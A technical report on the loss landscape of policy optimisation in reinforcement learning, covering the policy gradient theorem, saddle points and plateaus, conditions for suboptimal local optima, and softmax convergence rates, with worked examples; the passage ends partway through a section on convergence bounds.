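# The loss landscape of policy optimisation: saddle points, curvature and second-order methods in reinforcement learning

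## What is the loss landscape of a policy?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting in an environment and receiving numerical rewards. Its policy is the rule that turns its current situation into an action. In most modern systems this rule is a function with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. Policy optimisation means changing θ to increase the expected total reward, J(θ). If each setting of θ is a point on a map and J(θ) is the height at that point, the heights form a landscape with slopes, plains, peaks and passes. Training algorithms use the slope at the current θ, and sometimes the way the surface bends there, so the shape of the landscape determines how fast they climb and where they stop.

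Throughout this report, J is maximised and the loss is −J. A peak of J is therefore a valley of the loss, and every curvature changes sign. Control theory studies many of the same problems but minimises a cost. Control theorists also call the environment the "plant" and the agent the "controller" (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*).

### The decision problem

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) defines it by six parts: a set of states; a set of actions; a transition model P(s′|s,a), the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s; a reward r(s,a); a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1; and a distribution ρ over starting states. "Markov" means the model assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

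A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards, and a trajectory that reaches an end is an episode. The return from time t is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Discounting keeps this sum finite when the interaction never ends, and it gives more weight to earlier rewards. In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is discounted to 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and to 0.84 if it needs 17.

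The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from s if the agent takes action a first and then follows the policy. Their difference is the advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which is positive when a is better than the policy's average action in that state. The objective J(θ) is the value of the starting state, averaged over ρ.

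The landscape also depends on how θ determines the action probabilities. A softmax policy assigns each action a score, called a logit, then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. In a tabular problem, one small enough to list every state, each state-action pair can have its own logit. A neural network instead computes the logits from a description of the state. For continuous actions such as motor torques, the network commonly outputs the mean of a normal distribution from which the agent draws its action.

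### The policy gradient

The gradient ∇J(θ) is the vector of partial derivatives of J, one per parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest ascent. Computing it looks hard because a change in θ alters the agent's actions, which alter the states that come next, and the agent usually has no formula for how the environment responds.

A short calculation removes the difficulty. The probability of a trajectory is a product: the probability of the starting state, times π(a₀|s₀), times P(s₁|s₀,a₀), times π(a₁|s₁), and so on. For any probability p that depends on θ, ∇p = p ∇log p, so the gradient of the expected return equals the expectation of the return multiplied by ∇log p. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms for the environment do not contain θ, so their derivatives are zero. Only the terms ∇log π(a|s) survive. Rewards that the agent collected before an action cannot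 depend on that action, and those cross terms average to zero as well. What remains is the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ Q(s,a) ∇log π(a|s) ]

The expectation is over actions drawn from the policy and states drawn from its discounted state visitation distribution, which is roughly the share of time the policy spends in each state, with early visits counting more. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 1999) gave the theorem in its general form. The formula contains the state distribution but not its derivative, which is why, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), sampled trajectories suffice to estimate the gradient. For the same reason, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, the method works with black-box simulators, physical robots and reward models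 built from human preferences.

The simplest estimator is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. One update goes as follows.

1. Run the current policy for a number of complete episodes and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. Work backwards through each episode to obtain the return from every step, using Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁.
3. Multiply each ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) by γᵗGₜ, add these up within each episode, and average over the episodes.
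4. Add a small multiple η of the result, the step size, to θ, and collect new episodes with the changed policy.

Here a single observed return replaces Q. It is correct on average but varies a great deal between episodes, a trade-off that *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains. The usual way to reduce this variation is to subtract a baseline b(s) from the return. The action probabilities in a state always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and subtracting the baseline does not change the average gradient estimate. With b(s) = V(s), the advantage replaces Q. Actor-critic methods learn an estimate of the value function (the critic) alongside the policy (the actor).

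Even so, the gradient may not be a good direction in the long run. Sutton and colleagues proved convergence only to a locally optimal policy, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the standard caution that the gradient is only a local direction and does not guarantee a global optimum. The curvature of the landscape determines what this local information can miss.

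### Slope, curvature and stationary points

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of J. Together with the gradient g it describes the landscape near θ. For a small change δ in the parameters,

J(θ + δ) ≈ J(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The eigenvectors of H are the principal directions of curvature, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. J bends upwards in directions with positive eigenvalues and downwards in directions with negative ones.

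At a stationary point the gradient is zero, so no small step improves J to first order. If all eigenvalues of the Hessian are negative, the point is a local maximum, better than everything nearby but possibly much worse than the best policy. If all are positive, it is a local minimum. A saddle point is a stationary point where J rises in some directions and falls in others, like a mountain pass. *Escaping From Saddle Points* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2015) singled out the benign kind, the strict saddle, where the Hessian can be used to find a direction that improves J. This means the Hessian has at least one positive eigenvalue. The paper minimises its objective, so its definition requires a negative one.

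At some saddles, the Hessian offers no escape direction. *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization* (Anandkumar and Ge, 2016) gives the example of the "monkey saddle", the function y³ − 3x²y. At the origin its gradient and Hessian are both zero, but along the y-axis the function is y³, which rises on one side and falls on the other. Only the third derivative distinguishes this point from an optimum. *Escaping High-order Saddles in Policy Optimization for Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) calls such points high-order saddles and studies a control problem in which they occur.

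A plateau is a region where the gradient is very small even though the policy is far from optimal. Anandkumar and Ge describe plateaus around saddles whose Hessian is singular (has a zero eigenvalue), but a plateau can also occur without a stationary point at its centre, as in the example below.

Curvature also limits the step size. The smoothness constant β is an upper bound on the absolute value of every eigenvalue of H at every θ, so the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. A gradient step of size η then raises J by at least η(1 − βη/2) times the squared length of the gradient, so a step with η below 2/β never lowers J. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that β = 5/2 suffices for a softmax policy in a one-state problem with rewards between 0 and 1, however many actions there are. They therefore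 use η = 1/β = 2/5.

### A two-action example

The smallest interesting landscape has one state and two actions, with rewards 1 and 0.9. Let d be the logit of the better action minus the logit of the other. The probability of the better action is then the logistic function of d, s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), and the objective is

J = s · 1 + (1 − s) · 0.9 = 0.9 + 0.1s.

The derivative of s with respect to d is s(1 − s). The slope of J is therefore 0.1s(1 − s), and differentiating again gives the curvature, 0.1s(1 − s)(1 − 2s).

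| s | d | J | Slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 0.901 | 0.00099 | +0.00097 |
| 0.21 | −1.32 | 0.921 | 0.0166 | +0.0096 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.950 | 0.0250 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.999 | 0.00099 | −0.00097 |

The curve is a stretched S, nearly flat at both ends. At s = 0.01 the agent almost always takes the worse action, and the curve bends upwards. At s = 0.99 the policy is nearly optimal and the slope is the same, but the curve bends downwards. The size of the gradient alone therefore cannot distinguish a bad policy from a good one, but the sign of the curvature can. The slope is never zero at any finite d, and J approaches its upper limit of 1 only as d goes to infinity, so the left end is a plateau with no saddle point or local optimum.

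The one-state gradient formula of Mei and colleagues explains the flatness. The derivative with respect to an action's logit is the action's probability times its advantage, which is the amount by which its reward exceeds the expected reward. At s = 0.01, the better action has an advantage of 0.099, but multiplying by its probability of 0.01 reduces the slope to 0.00099.

Including curvature gives a better estimate of how much a step will change J. Increasing d by 1 from s = 0.01 raises J by 0.00167. The estimate is 0.00099 using the slope alone and 0.00148 using both slope and curvature.

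Sampling makes the plateau harder to escape. At s = 0.01, the agent takes the worse action in 99 episodes out of 100, and each time REINFORCE without a baseline estimates the slope as −0.009. In the remaining episode, the estimate is +0.99. The average is the correct 0.00099, but nearly every episode pushes d the wrong way, and it takes about 10,000 episodes to reduce the standard error of the average to the size of the slope. Subtracting the expected reward as a baseline reduces this to about 100 episodes.

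This example shares two more features with larger problems. First, if both logits count as parameters, adding the same number to each leaves the policy unchanged, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue everywhere. This flat direction comes from redundancy in the parameters and is harmless. Second, the largest curvature in the two-logit version is about 0.019, far below the general bound of 5/2. A smoothness constant has to cover the worst case, so a step size based on it can be much smaller than necessary.

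### How the objective differs from a supervised loss

Ge and colleagues write the usual supervised learning problem as minimising the average of a loss φ(w,x) over examples x from a distribution D. D may be unknown, but it stays the same while the parameters w change. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own data, so changing its parameters θ also changes which states the agent sees.

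Suppose an agent makes two decisions. In the first state, it moves on to a second state with probability p; otherwise the episode ends without reward. There it picks the rewarding action with probability q and receives 1. Without discounting, the expected return is J = pq. The slope with respect to q is p, so an agent that rarely reaches the second state has almost no gradient for improving its behaviour there. If the agent were instead trained on a fixed dataset in which the second state made up a share w of the examples, the objective would be wq, and its slope in q would be w regardless of the agent's first decision.

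The product J = pq also shows why guarantees are hard to obtain. A concave function never dips below the straight line between two of its points, and each of its stationary points is a global maximum. J is not concave, because it is 0 at p = q = 0 and 1 at p = q = 1 but only 0.25 halfway between them, where the line is at 0.5. Both slopes are also zero at p = q = 0, even though J is at its lowest there. Agarwal and colleagues prove that J can be non-concave both when the parameters are the action probabilities themselves and when they are softmax logits. They also describe how zero gradients arise more generally when only a few states carry reward, since a policy that never visits those states has zero gradient however poor it is. Computing the gradient exactly does not help, because its true value is zero.

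### First-order and second-order methods

A first-order method chooses its steps using only gradients. A second-order method also uses the Hessian, or some approximation to the curvature, to choose the direction or length of the step. This extra information is useful in cases like the example above, where the gradient is the same at both ends of the curve. The drawback is the size of the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a policy with a million parameters.

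The experiments on neural-network policies repeatedly use three first-order algorithms. Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) gives each parameter its own step size, computed from running averages of its gradient and of the gradient's square. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO; Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) collects a fresh batch of experience, takes many gradient steps on it, and clips the objective so that it gains nothing from moving action probabilities far from their old values. Soft actor-critic (SAC; Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) reuses stored experience and maximises reward plus entropy, a measure of how random the actions are.

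PPO uses clipping because the policy generates its own training data. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues scored each variant on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result in the comparison. Taking repeated steps on the same batch without clipping or any other restraint averaged −0.39, worse than a random policy, although the average was negative only because of a collapse on one task. The best clipping setting scored 0.82.

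PPO and SAC also optimise objectives that differ somewhat from J. SAC adds an entropy term to J. The gradient of PPO's surrogate objective equals the policy gradient at the policy that collected the batch, but the surrogate holds the visited states fixed, so its curvature leaves out how an update changes the states the agent visits. In the usual implementation, PPO supplies a gradient and Adam turns it into a step.

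## When can gradient ascent end at a suboptimal local optimum?

Because J is not concave, general optimisation theory guarantees only that gradient ascent approaches a stationary point, which could be a poor policy. But when the policy is a table whose parameters are the probabilities of each action in each state, every stationary point is optimal as long as training covers the right states. Agarwal and colleagues prove this using gradient domination, a property that bounds a policy's distance from the optimum by a multiple of its gradient.

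### Gradient domination in a table of probabilities

The proof starts from the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. It compares any two policies π′ and π:

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ A(s,a) ]

Here A is the advantage under the old policy π, but the expectation is over the states and actions of the new policy π′. The formula holds because the advantage of each action is the expected value of r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the value function of π. When these terms are discounted and summed along a trajectory of π′, every V cancels except that of the starting state, which leaves the return of π′ minus the value of π.

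Let π′ be an optimal policy π*, and let d*(s) and d(s) be the state visitation distributions of π* and the current policy. We can then turn the lemma into a statement about the gradient in three steps.

1. In each state, replace the optimal policy's action with the action that has the largest advantage. This can only increase the sum, so the gap J(π*) − J(π) is at most 1/(1−γ) · Σ d*(s) maxₐ A(s,a).
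2. The gradient contains d(s), not d*(s). Multiply and divide each term by d(s), then take the largest ratio d*(s)/d(s) outside the sum. The inequality survives because the largest advantage in a state is never negative.
3. The derivative of J with respect to π(a|s) is d(s)Q(s,a)/(1−γ). The remaining sum, 1/(1−γ) · Σ d(s) maxₐ A(s,a), therefore equals the largest first-order gain from moving towards any other table of probabilities. Call this gain G.

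The result is

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ maxₛ [d*(s)/d(s)] · G.

At a stationary point G is zero, so the policy is optimal, provided that the ratio is finite.

The ratio changes with the current policy, but it has an upper bound that does not. Let μ be the distribution of starting states used in training, which may differ from the distribution ρ used to evaluate the final policy. The first step of each episode accounts for a share 1−γ of discounted visits, so d(s) is at least (1−γ)μ(s). The ratio is therefore at most D/(1−γ), where D, the distribution mismatch coefficient, is the largest value of d*(s)/μ(s). D equals 1 if μ matches the distribution of the optimal policy's visits, and it is infinite if the optimal policy visits a state where training never starts.

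Coverage removes the bad stationary point in the two-decision example from the previous section. The original objective, J = pq, has zero slope at p = q = 0, the worst policy. If half of the training episodes start in the second state, the objective becomes ½pq + ½q, and its slope in q is at least ½ everywhere.

### How many updates the theorem requires

Projected gradient ascent takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest valid table of probabilities. For rewards between 0 and 1, Agarwal and colleagues prove that it finds a policy within ε of the optimum once the number of updates T exceeds

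64γ|S||A|D² / ((1−γ)⁶ε²),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The guarantee is for the best policy found along the way, not necessarily the last one.

With a discount factor of 0.99, returns can reach 100. For a problem with 10 states, 2 actions and perfect coverage (D = 1), the theorem guarantees a policy whose return is within 1 of the best only after about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ updates, or 40 years at a million updates per second.

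Easy problems need far fewer updates than the bound. For example, suppose a problem has one state, two actions with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and the same discount, so J is linear in the probability of the better action. With the theorem's step size, (1−γ)³/(2γ|A|) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, projected gradient ascent takes about 713,000 updates to get from the worst policy to within 1 of the optimal J, while the bound is 1.3 × 10¹⁴. With a step size of 0.2, it reaches the optimum in one update.

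The bound is loose because it multiplies several worst cases. Of the six factors of 1/(1−γ), three come from the smoothness constant, two from squaring the 1/(1−γ) in the gradient domination inequality, and one from the largest possible initial gap. The theorem is therefore useful for what it rules out, but it gives little information about how long training takes in practice.

Softmax policies need a different proof because, as in the two-action example, the slope with respect to a logit can be tiny even where the slope with respect to the probability is large. Agarwal and colleagues prove that exact gradient ascent with small enough steps converges to the optimum if every state has a positive starting probability. Convergence can be slow, as the next section explains.

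### A condition on the policy class

Most policies are not full tables. In *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, Bhandari and Russo (2019) identified the property of a table that makes the result hold and found that many smaller classes share it. Their condition uses policy improvement, the basic step of policy iteration. In every state, this step switches to the action with the highest Q under the current policy. A class is closed under policy improvement if applying this step to any policy in the class gives another policy in the class.

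They also require that a simpler, one-step problem has no suboptimal stationary points. In this problem, the states visited and the Q values stay fixed at those of the current policy, and only the choice of action changes. For a tabular policy, the one-step objective is linear, so it meets the requirement even though J itself is not concave.

Suppose θ is a stationary point of J. By the policy gradient theorem, the gradient of J at θ equals the gradient of the one-step objective there, so θ is also stationary for the one-step problem. It must therefore be the best solution to that problem within the class. By closure, no policy outside the class does better on the one-step problem either. Policy improvement therefore yields no gain in the states that training covers. If these include every state that matters, the policy is optimal.

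Closure is a much weaker requirement than containing every policy. It holds for linear policies in a standard linear control problem, which a later section covers, and for threshold rules, such as accepting the first offer above some price, in an optimal stopping problem. But closure is a stronger requirement than containing the best policy, and the difference matters below.

A policy class that contains the best policy has no suboptimal stationary points when the task has a fixed number of steps and the policy has separate parameters for each step. Bhandari and Russo show this by arguing backwards from the end. At a stationary point the last decision must be optimal, so the one before it must be too, and so on. The argument also requires that the one-step problem is well behaved and that training can start at every stage, including near the end. It covers inventory problems where the policy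 restocks to a set level that differs from period to period.

### Without coverage

Agarwal and colleagues left open whether softmax gradient ascent needs a positive starting probability in every state to reach an optimal policy. Mei and colleagues showed with a counterexample that it does. In their problem, the agent stays in the state where it starts, whatever it does. If training never starts in one of these states, the gradient for that state's logits is always zero, so they never change. Gradient ascent learns the best action in every other state but converges to a policy that is still suboptimal in that one.

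This answers the question formally, but the failure is mild because the final policy is optimal for the starting states used in training and falls short only when tested from other starting states. Mei and colleagues leave open whether the same can happen in "unichain" problems, in which every policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states.

A two-state problem from Bhandari and Russo shows a more serious failure, in which the training objective itself ends up far from its maximum. At each step, the agent is in the left or right state and chooses which state to be in next. Staying on the left gives a reward of −1, moving in either direction gives −2, and staying on the right gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.8, an agent that starts on the left gets a return of −5 if it stays there forever, but −2 if it crosses to the right and remains there.

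Let p be the probability of choosing right when on the left, and q the probability of choosing right when on the right. If every episode starts on the left and p = 0, the agent never reaches the right side, so J is −5 for every q and its slope in q is zero. The slope in p depends on q, because crossing increases J only if the agent is likely enough to stay on the right, which requires q above 0.75. At q = 0.5, the slope in p is −5. Projected gradient ascent that starts with a small p and q = 0.5 therefore drives p to zero and stops, even though the tabular parameterisation can represent the optimal policy.

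Still, *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) proves that in any fully observed problem with finitely many states and actions, a continuous path leads from every policy to an optimal one without J ever falling, so this point is not an isolated peak. The proof describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible frequencies form a convex set with flat faces, and J is linear on it, so J never falls along a straight line to the optimum. In the two-state problem, such a path first raises q to 1 while J stays at −5, and then raises p. Gradient ascent cannot find this path because J is flat along the first part.

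Coverage can also be poor but not absent. Agarwal and colleagues describe a chain of H + 2 states with four actions in each and a reward only at the far end. If the policy takes the right action with probability below ¼ in every state, the ratio in the gradient domination inequality grows at least as fast as 4ᴴ, which is about 10¹² for H = 20. The inequality then allows a tiny gradient at a very poor policy. This difficulty is specific to methods that judge a policy by its gradient, since algorithms that deliberately seek out unfamiliar states solve the same problem with a polynomial number of samples.

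### One probability for two states

In another version of the example, training covers both sides, but the agent chooses right with the same probability θ in every state. The policy class still contains the optimal policy, at θ = 1. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) uses this version as its running example, with a discount of 0.8 and episodes that start on the left with probability 0.6 and on the right with probability 0.4.

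The objective is simple enough to write down. The first step costs 0.6(1 + θ) + 0.4 · 2(1 − θ) on average. After that, the agent is on the right with probability θ, so each later step costs (1 − θ)(1 + 3θ). The later steps have a total discounted weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Adding these up and changing the sign gives

J(θ) = −5.4 − 7.8θ + 12θ².

This is a parabola that opens upwards. J is −5.4 at θ = 0, falls to −6.67 at θ = 0.325 and rises to −1.2 at θ = 1. Gradient ascent from any θ below 0.325 ends at θ = 0, a strict local optimum where the agent always goes left. If the initial θ is uniformly random, this happens about a third of the time. The slope at θ = 0 is −7.8, so J would increase if θ decreased further, but that would make a probability negative.

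The value −7.8 follows from the policy gradient theorem. At θ = 0, the discounted number of visits is 4.6 to the left state and 0.4 to the right state. Choosing right once in the left state and then going back to the old policy lowers the return by 1.8, because the agent is penalised for crossing and again for returning. Doing the same in the right state raises the return by 1.2. Weighting these changes by the visits gives 4.6 × (−1.8) + 0.4 × 1.2 = −7.8.

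Gradient ascent on a full table, with separate probabilities p and q, would escape this local optimum. The gain of 1.2 belongs to q alone, so q rises, and once it passes 0.75 the slope in p also turns positive. The single-parameter class is not closed under policy improvement, because the improved policy at θ = 0 goes left in the left state and right in the right state, which no single θ can express.

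DeWeese and Qu describe the policy gradient as myopic. Near θ = 0, a trajectory in which the agent goes right m times has a probability of order θᵐ, so trajectories in which it goes right two or more times contribute nothing to the slope at θ = 0. The agent benefits from going right only if it does so repeatedly, so the slope does not reflect that benefit.

Curvature provides some of the information that the slope lacks. The second derivative of J is +24 everywhere, and because J is exactly quadratic, the slope and curvature at θ = 0 are enough to predict correctly that any increase in θ of more than 0.65 improves the policy. A method limited to small steps cannot use this prediction. A plain Newton step would be even worse, because it jumps to the point where the quadratic model is flat. From every θ, that point is 0.325, the worst policy in the class.

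### Committing to a choice for k steps

DeWeese and Qu's remedy starts by treating a random policy as a probability distribution over deterministic policies. Ordinarily the agent draws a new deterministic policy from this distribution at every step. In their k-step version, it follows each one for k steps before drawing again. The k-step policy gradient is the gradient of the resulting objective, and it compares deterministic policies by how well each does over k steps.

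In the two-state problem, the agent now chooses between going right for k steps and going left for k steps. The same calculation as before gives the following.

| k | Slope at θ = 0 | Starting points that lead to θ = 0 | Largest gap the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.8 | below 0.325 | 64 |
| 2 | −1.13 | below 0.106 | 51.2 |
| 3 | +1.05 | none | 41.0 |

The bad optimum disappears at k = 3, as DeWeese and Qu also find in their simulation. For very large k, the objective becomes a straight line between the values of the two deterministic policies.

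The last column comes from the paper's general guarantee. At any stationary point of the k-step objective, including local optima on the boundary, the expected return of a deterministic policy drawn from the learned distribution is within 8γᵏg/(1−γ) of that of the best deterministic policy in the class, where g is the largest possible one-step cost or reward. Projected gradient ascent achieves the same bound plus an error proportional to 1/T. The bound requires neither closure nor coverage, which is unusual.

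The bound is also loose. In the two-state problem, the gap between the two endpoints is 4.2, and the theorem rules out the worse endpoint only when k is at least 14. With a discount of 0.99, k must be roughly 665 to bring the bound down to 1 per cent of g/(1−γ).

A large k takes a lot of computation, because scoring a deterministic policy means running it for k steps, repeatedly if the environment is random. As k grows, this approaches a full evaluation of every deterministic policy from every state. There can also be very many deterministic policies. Ten distinguishable situations and four actions give about a million, and the theorem for projected gradient ascent assumes one parameter for each. DeWeese and Qu test the method on very small problems and leave large-scale experiments to future work.

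### Partial observation without memory

The restriction in the two-state problem came from the choice of policy class, but often it comes from the environment, because different states look the same to the agent. A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone, so it has to treat such states alike. An agent with a single θ for both sides behaves exactly like an agent that observes nothing, which Müller and Montúfar call a blind controller.

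In their geometric picture, J is still linear in the state-action frequencies, but the frequencies that the agent can produce now form a curved set. A linear function on a curved set can have several peaks. For a blind controller with two actions and n states, they prove that a generic problem has at most n stationary points strictly between the two deterministic policies, or n + 2 including those two policies. The two-state problem has one stationary point between them and three in total.

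They also ran gradient ascent on a small example with two states and two actions. The first action leads to state 1 and the second to state 2, and the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it stays in the same state. The agent always observes A in state 1, and observes A or B with equal probability in state 2. The discount factor is 0.5, and they scale returns so that the maximum is 1. The best memoryless policy takes the first action on A and the second on B, for a return of 0.833. Of 15 softmax policy gradient runs from random initial policies, 5 ended at a strict local optimum with a return of 0.747, where the agent takes the same action whatever it observes.

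Suppose that the agent always takes the second action. It then spends three quarters of its discounted time in state 2, so when it observes A, it is more often in state 2 than in state 1. Trying the first action on A gains 0.25 in state 1 but loses 0.75 in state 2, so the gradient points away from it. A would become good evidence of state 1 only if the agent first changed its behaviour. Müller and Montúfar stress that the local optimum is a property of J, not of the softmax, so any method that searches only nearby policies can end there.

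No method is likely to avoid suboptimal local optima in every case, because finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard in general. Memory helps to the extent that it lets the agent tell states apart. But a policy that remembers its last few observations is mathematically a memoryless policy for a larger problem, so suboptimal local optima remain possible.

The k-step guarantee is also less useful under partial observation, because it compares the result with the best deterministic policy, which can perform poorly in that setting. In a grid world that Müller and Montúfar study, the agent sees only which directions are open. In corridor cells that look alike, the best memoryless policy moves left or right with nearly equal probability. A deterministic policy would always go the same way in these cells, so it could never reach the goal from some starting points.

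### Exponentially many local optima in a one-step problem

Chen, Gummadi and colleagues (2019) show in *Surrogate Objectives for Batch Policy Optimization in One-Step Decision Making* that the number of local optima can grow exponentially with the number of actions and input features. Lazić, Hao and colleagues (2021) discuss this result in *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* because it concerns an objective used in several popular algorithms, including TRPO, the predecessor of PPO.

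That objective is the expected advantage over a fixed batch of states,

L(θ) = E[ A(s,a) ],

with s drawn from the batch, a drawn from the new policy, and A estimated for the old policy. Algorithms of this family maximise L, or something close to it, at each round of training. Like PPO's surrogate, L holds the visited states fixed, so it is not J. The two coincide, up to a constant, only when the task consists of a single decision. The theorem is a worst case for softmax policies with linear logits, and a single observation is enough to produce it. As Lazić and colleagues point out, the difficulty arises when the policy has too few free parameters to set its logits independently.

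A policy with three actions and one parameter shows how this can happen. Its logits are −w, 0 and w, and the rewards are 0.9, 0 and 1. The expected reward tends to 0.9 as w goes to minus infinity and to 1 as w goes to plus infinity, but at w = 0 it is only 0.633. To shift from the first action to the third, the policy has to make the middle action more likely along the way, and that action has zero reward. Gradient ascent from any w below about −0.158 therefore converges to an expected reward of 0.9. With three independent logits, the policy could move probability directly from the first action to the third, and the one-state result of Mei and colleagues guarantees convergence to the best action.

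The exponential count is therefore a reason for caution with policies that have too few parameters, but it does not show that J has exponentially many local optima for the large networks now commonly used.

### What this means for neural networks

A neural network is a restricted policy class, because its weights affect many states at once, as the single θ did. But if its inputs distinguish left from right, even a small network is flexible enough to represent "left on the left, right on the right", the improved policy that was missing from the two-state class.

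Bhandari and Russo bound how far any stationary point is from the optimum when the policy class is approximately closed, meaning that it can carry out every policy improvement step up to a small error. A large network may well come close to closure. But the theorem also requires the one-step problem to have no bad stationary points, and nobody has proved this for networks in general.

The gradient may not lead to the improved policy even when the network can represent it. One example is the two-state problem with a network that almost always goes left. Changing the weights to discourage "right" in the left state also changes what the network does in the right state, by an amount that depends on the angle between the gradients of the two logit differences. The push away from "right" in the left state has a strength of 8.28 (4.6 × 1.8), while the push towards "right" in the right state has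 a strength of 0.48 (0.4 × 1.2). If the two gradients have the same length, the first update makes "right" more likely in the right state only if the cosine of the angle is below 0.48/8.28, or about 0.06, which means the network has to treat the two states as almost unrelated. This applies only to the start of training. As "right" becomes rarer in the left state, the push from that state weakens, and the network may still recover.

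Experiments give some support to the idea that capacity helps. Lazić and colleagues trained policies to balance a pole on a cart, using gradient steps on L and limiting how far each round could move the policy. With linear logits, performance oscillated more than with methods that instead penalised changes to the policy. Replacing the linear policy with a network of three layers of 32 units tended to improve the results, and they suggest capacity as one possible explanation. The evidence is weak. It consists of learning curves from five runs per method on an easy task, and learning curves cannot show whether a run stopped at a local optimum.

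Extra capacity does not remove the other two causes of bad optima, partial observability and insufficient exploration. A memoryless network of any size gives the same output for two states that produce the same input. If training never reaches a state, the gradient contains no information about what to do there.

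## How does curvature set the speed of policy gradient, and why can it stall?

Even without suboptimal local optima, gradient ascent can take a very long time to reach a good policy, either because high curvature forces it to take small steps or because the gradient is small on a plateau.

### Curvature and the step size

A gradient step of size η has a guaranteed gain of η(1 − βη/2)‖∇J‖², where β is the smoothness constant and ‖∇J‖ is the length of the gradient. This gain is largest at η = 1/β, where it equals ‖∇J‖²/(2β). Doubling β therefore halves both the best step size and the guaranteed gain.

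While β = 5/2 is enough for a one-state softmax problem, Mei and colleagues give β = 8/(1−γ)³ for a Markov decision process with rewards between 0 and 1. The cube comes from the second derivative of J, which involves pairs of time steps at which a change in the parameters can alter the agent's action. Discounting leaves effectively about 1/(1−γ)² such pairs, and each contributes in proportion to a return that can be as large as 1/(1−γ).

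The table shows what this means for long horizons. For a state with two actions, the last column gives the fewest updates that could raise the better action's probability from 0.5 to 0.99. This minimum assumes that the agent spends all its time in that state and that the two actions differ in value as much as possible.

| γ | β | Step size 1/β | Fewest updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8,000 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ | about 4,300 |
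| 0.99 | 8 million | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | about 43,000 |
| 0.999 | 8 billion | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 430,000 |

These step sizes are smaller than they need to be. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, point out that Agarwal and colleagues' analysis guarantees improvement at every update for any η below (1−γ)²/5. At γ = 0.99, this limit is 160 times the step size in the table. Even with larger steps, the gradient can almost vanish, which is a more serious problem.

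### Why the gradient can be small at a bad policy

When a policy is stored as a table of probabilities and coverage is good, gradient domination bounds the distance from the optimum by a fixed multiple of the gradient's size. Softmax policies satisfy only a weaker version, which Mei and colleagues call a non-uniform Łojasiewicz inequality.

In a one-state problem, the proof takes one line. The derivative of J with respect to the logit of action a is π(a)(r(a) − J). A vector is at least as long as any one of its components, so consider the component for the best action, a*. Its reward r(a*) is the highest achievable value of J, so r(a*) − J is the gap δ between the current policy and the optimum. Therefore

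‖∇J‖ ≥ π(a*) · δ.

The inequality is non-uniform because the multiplier π(a*) changes with the policy and can be arbitrarily close to zero. Mei and colleagues show that no positive constant can replace it, using three actions with rewards of 5, 4 and 4 and probabilities of 2ε, ½ − 2ε and ½. As ε shrinks, the gap stays close to 1, but the gradient's length is at most 3ε.

With many states, the inequality becomes

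‖∇J‖ ≥ minₛ π(a*(s)|s) / ( √|S| · maxₛ [d*(s)/d(s)] ) · (J* − J),

where a*(s) is the best action in state s, J* is the optimal value of J, and d* and d are the state visitation distributions of the optimal and current policies. The gradient can therefore be tiny at a bad policy for two reasons. The policy may almost never choose the best action in some state, or it may almost never reach a state that the optimal policy visits. Each produces a different kind of plateau.

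### Upper and lower bounds of order 1/t

Combining smoothness with the inequality gives a convergence rate. In a one-state problem with η = 2/5, each update raises J by at least ‖∇J‖²/5. Let c be the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in the run. Then

δₜ₊₁ ≤ δₜ − (c²/5) δₜ².

Taking reciprocals shows that 1/δ grows by at least c²/5 per update. After t updates, the gap is therefore at most 5/(c²t).

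This bound is useful only if c is positive, which Mei and colleagues prove by showing that every run eventually enters a region where the best action's probability can only rise. If all K actions start with equal probability, the run starts in this region, so c = 1/K and the gap is at most 5K²/t. With three actions, 4,500 updates bring the gap to 0.01 or less.

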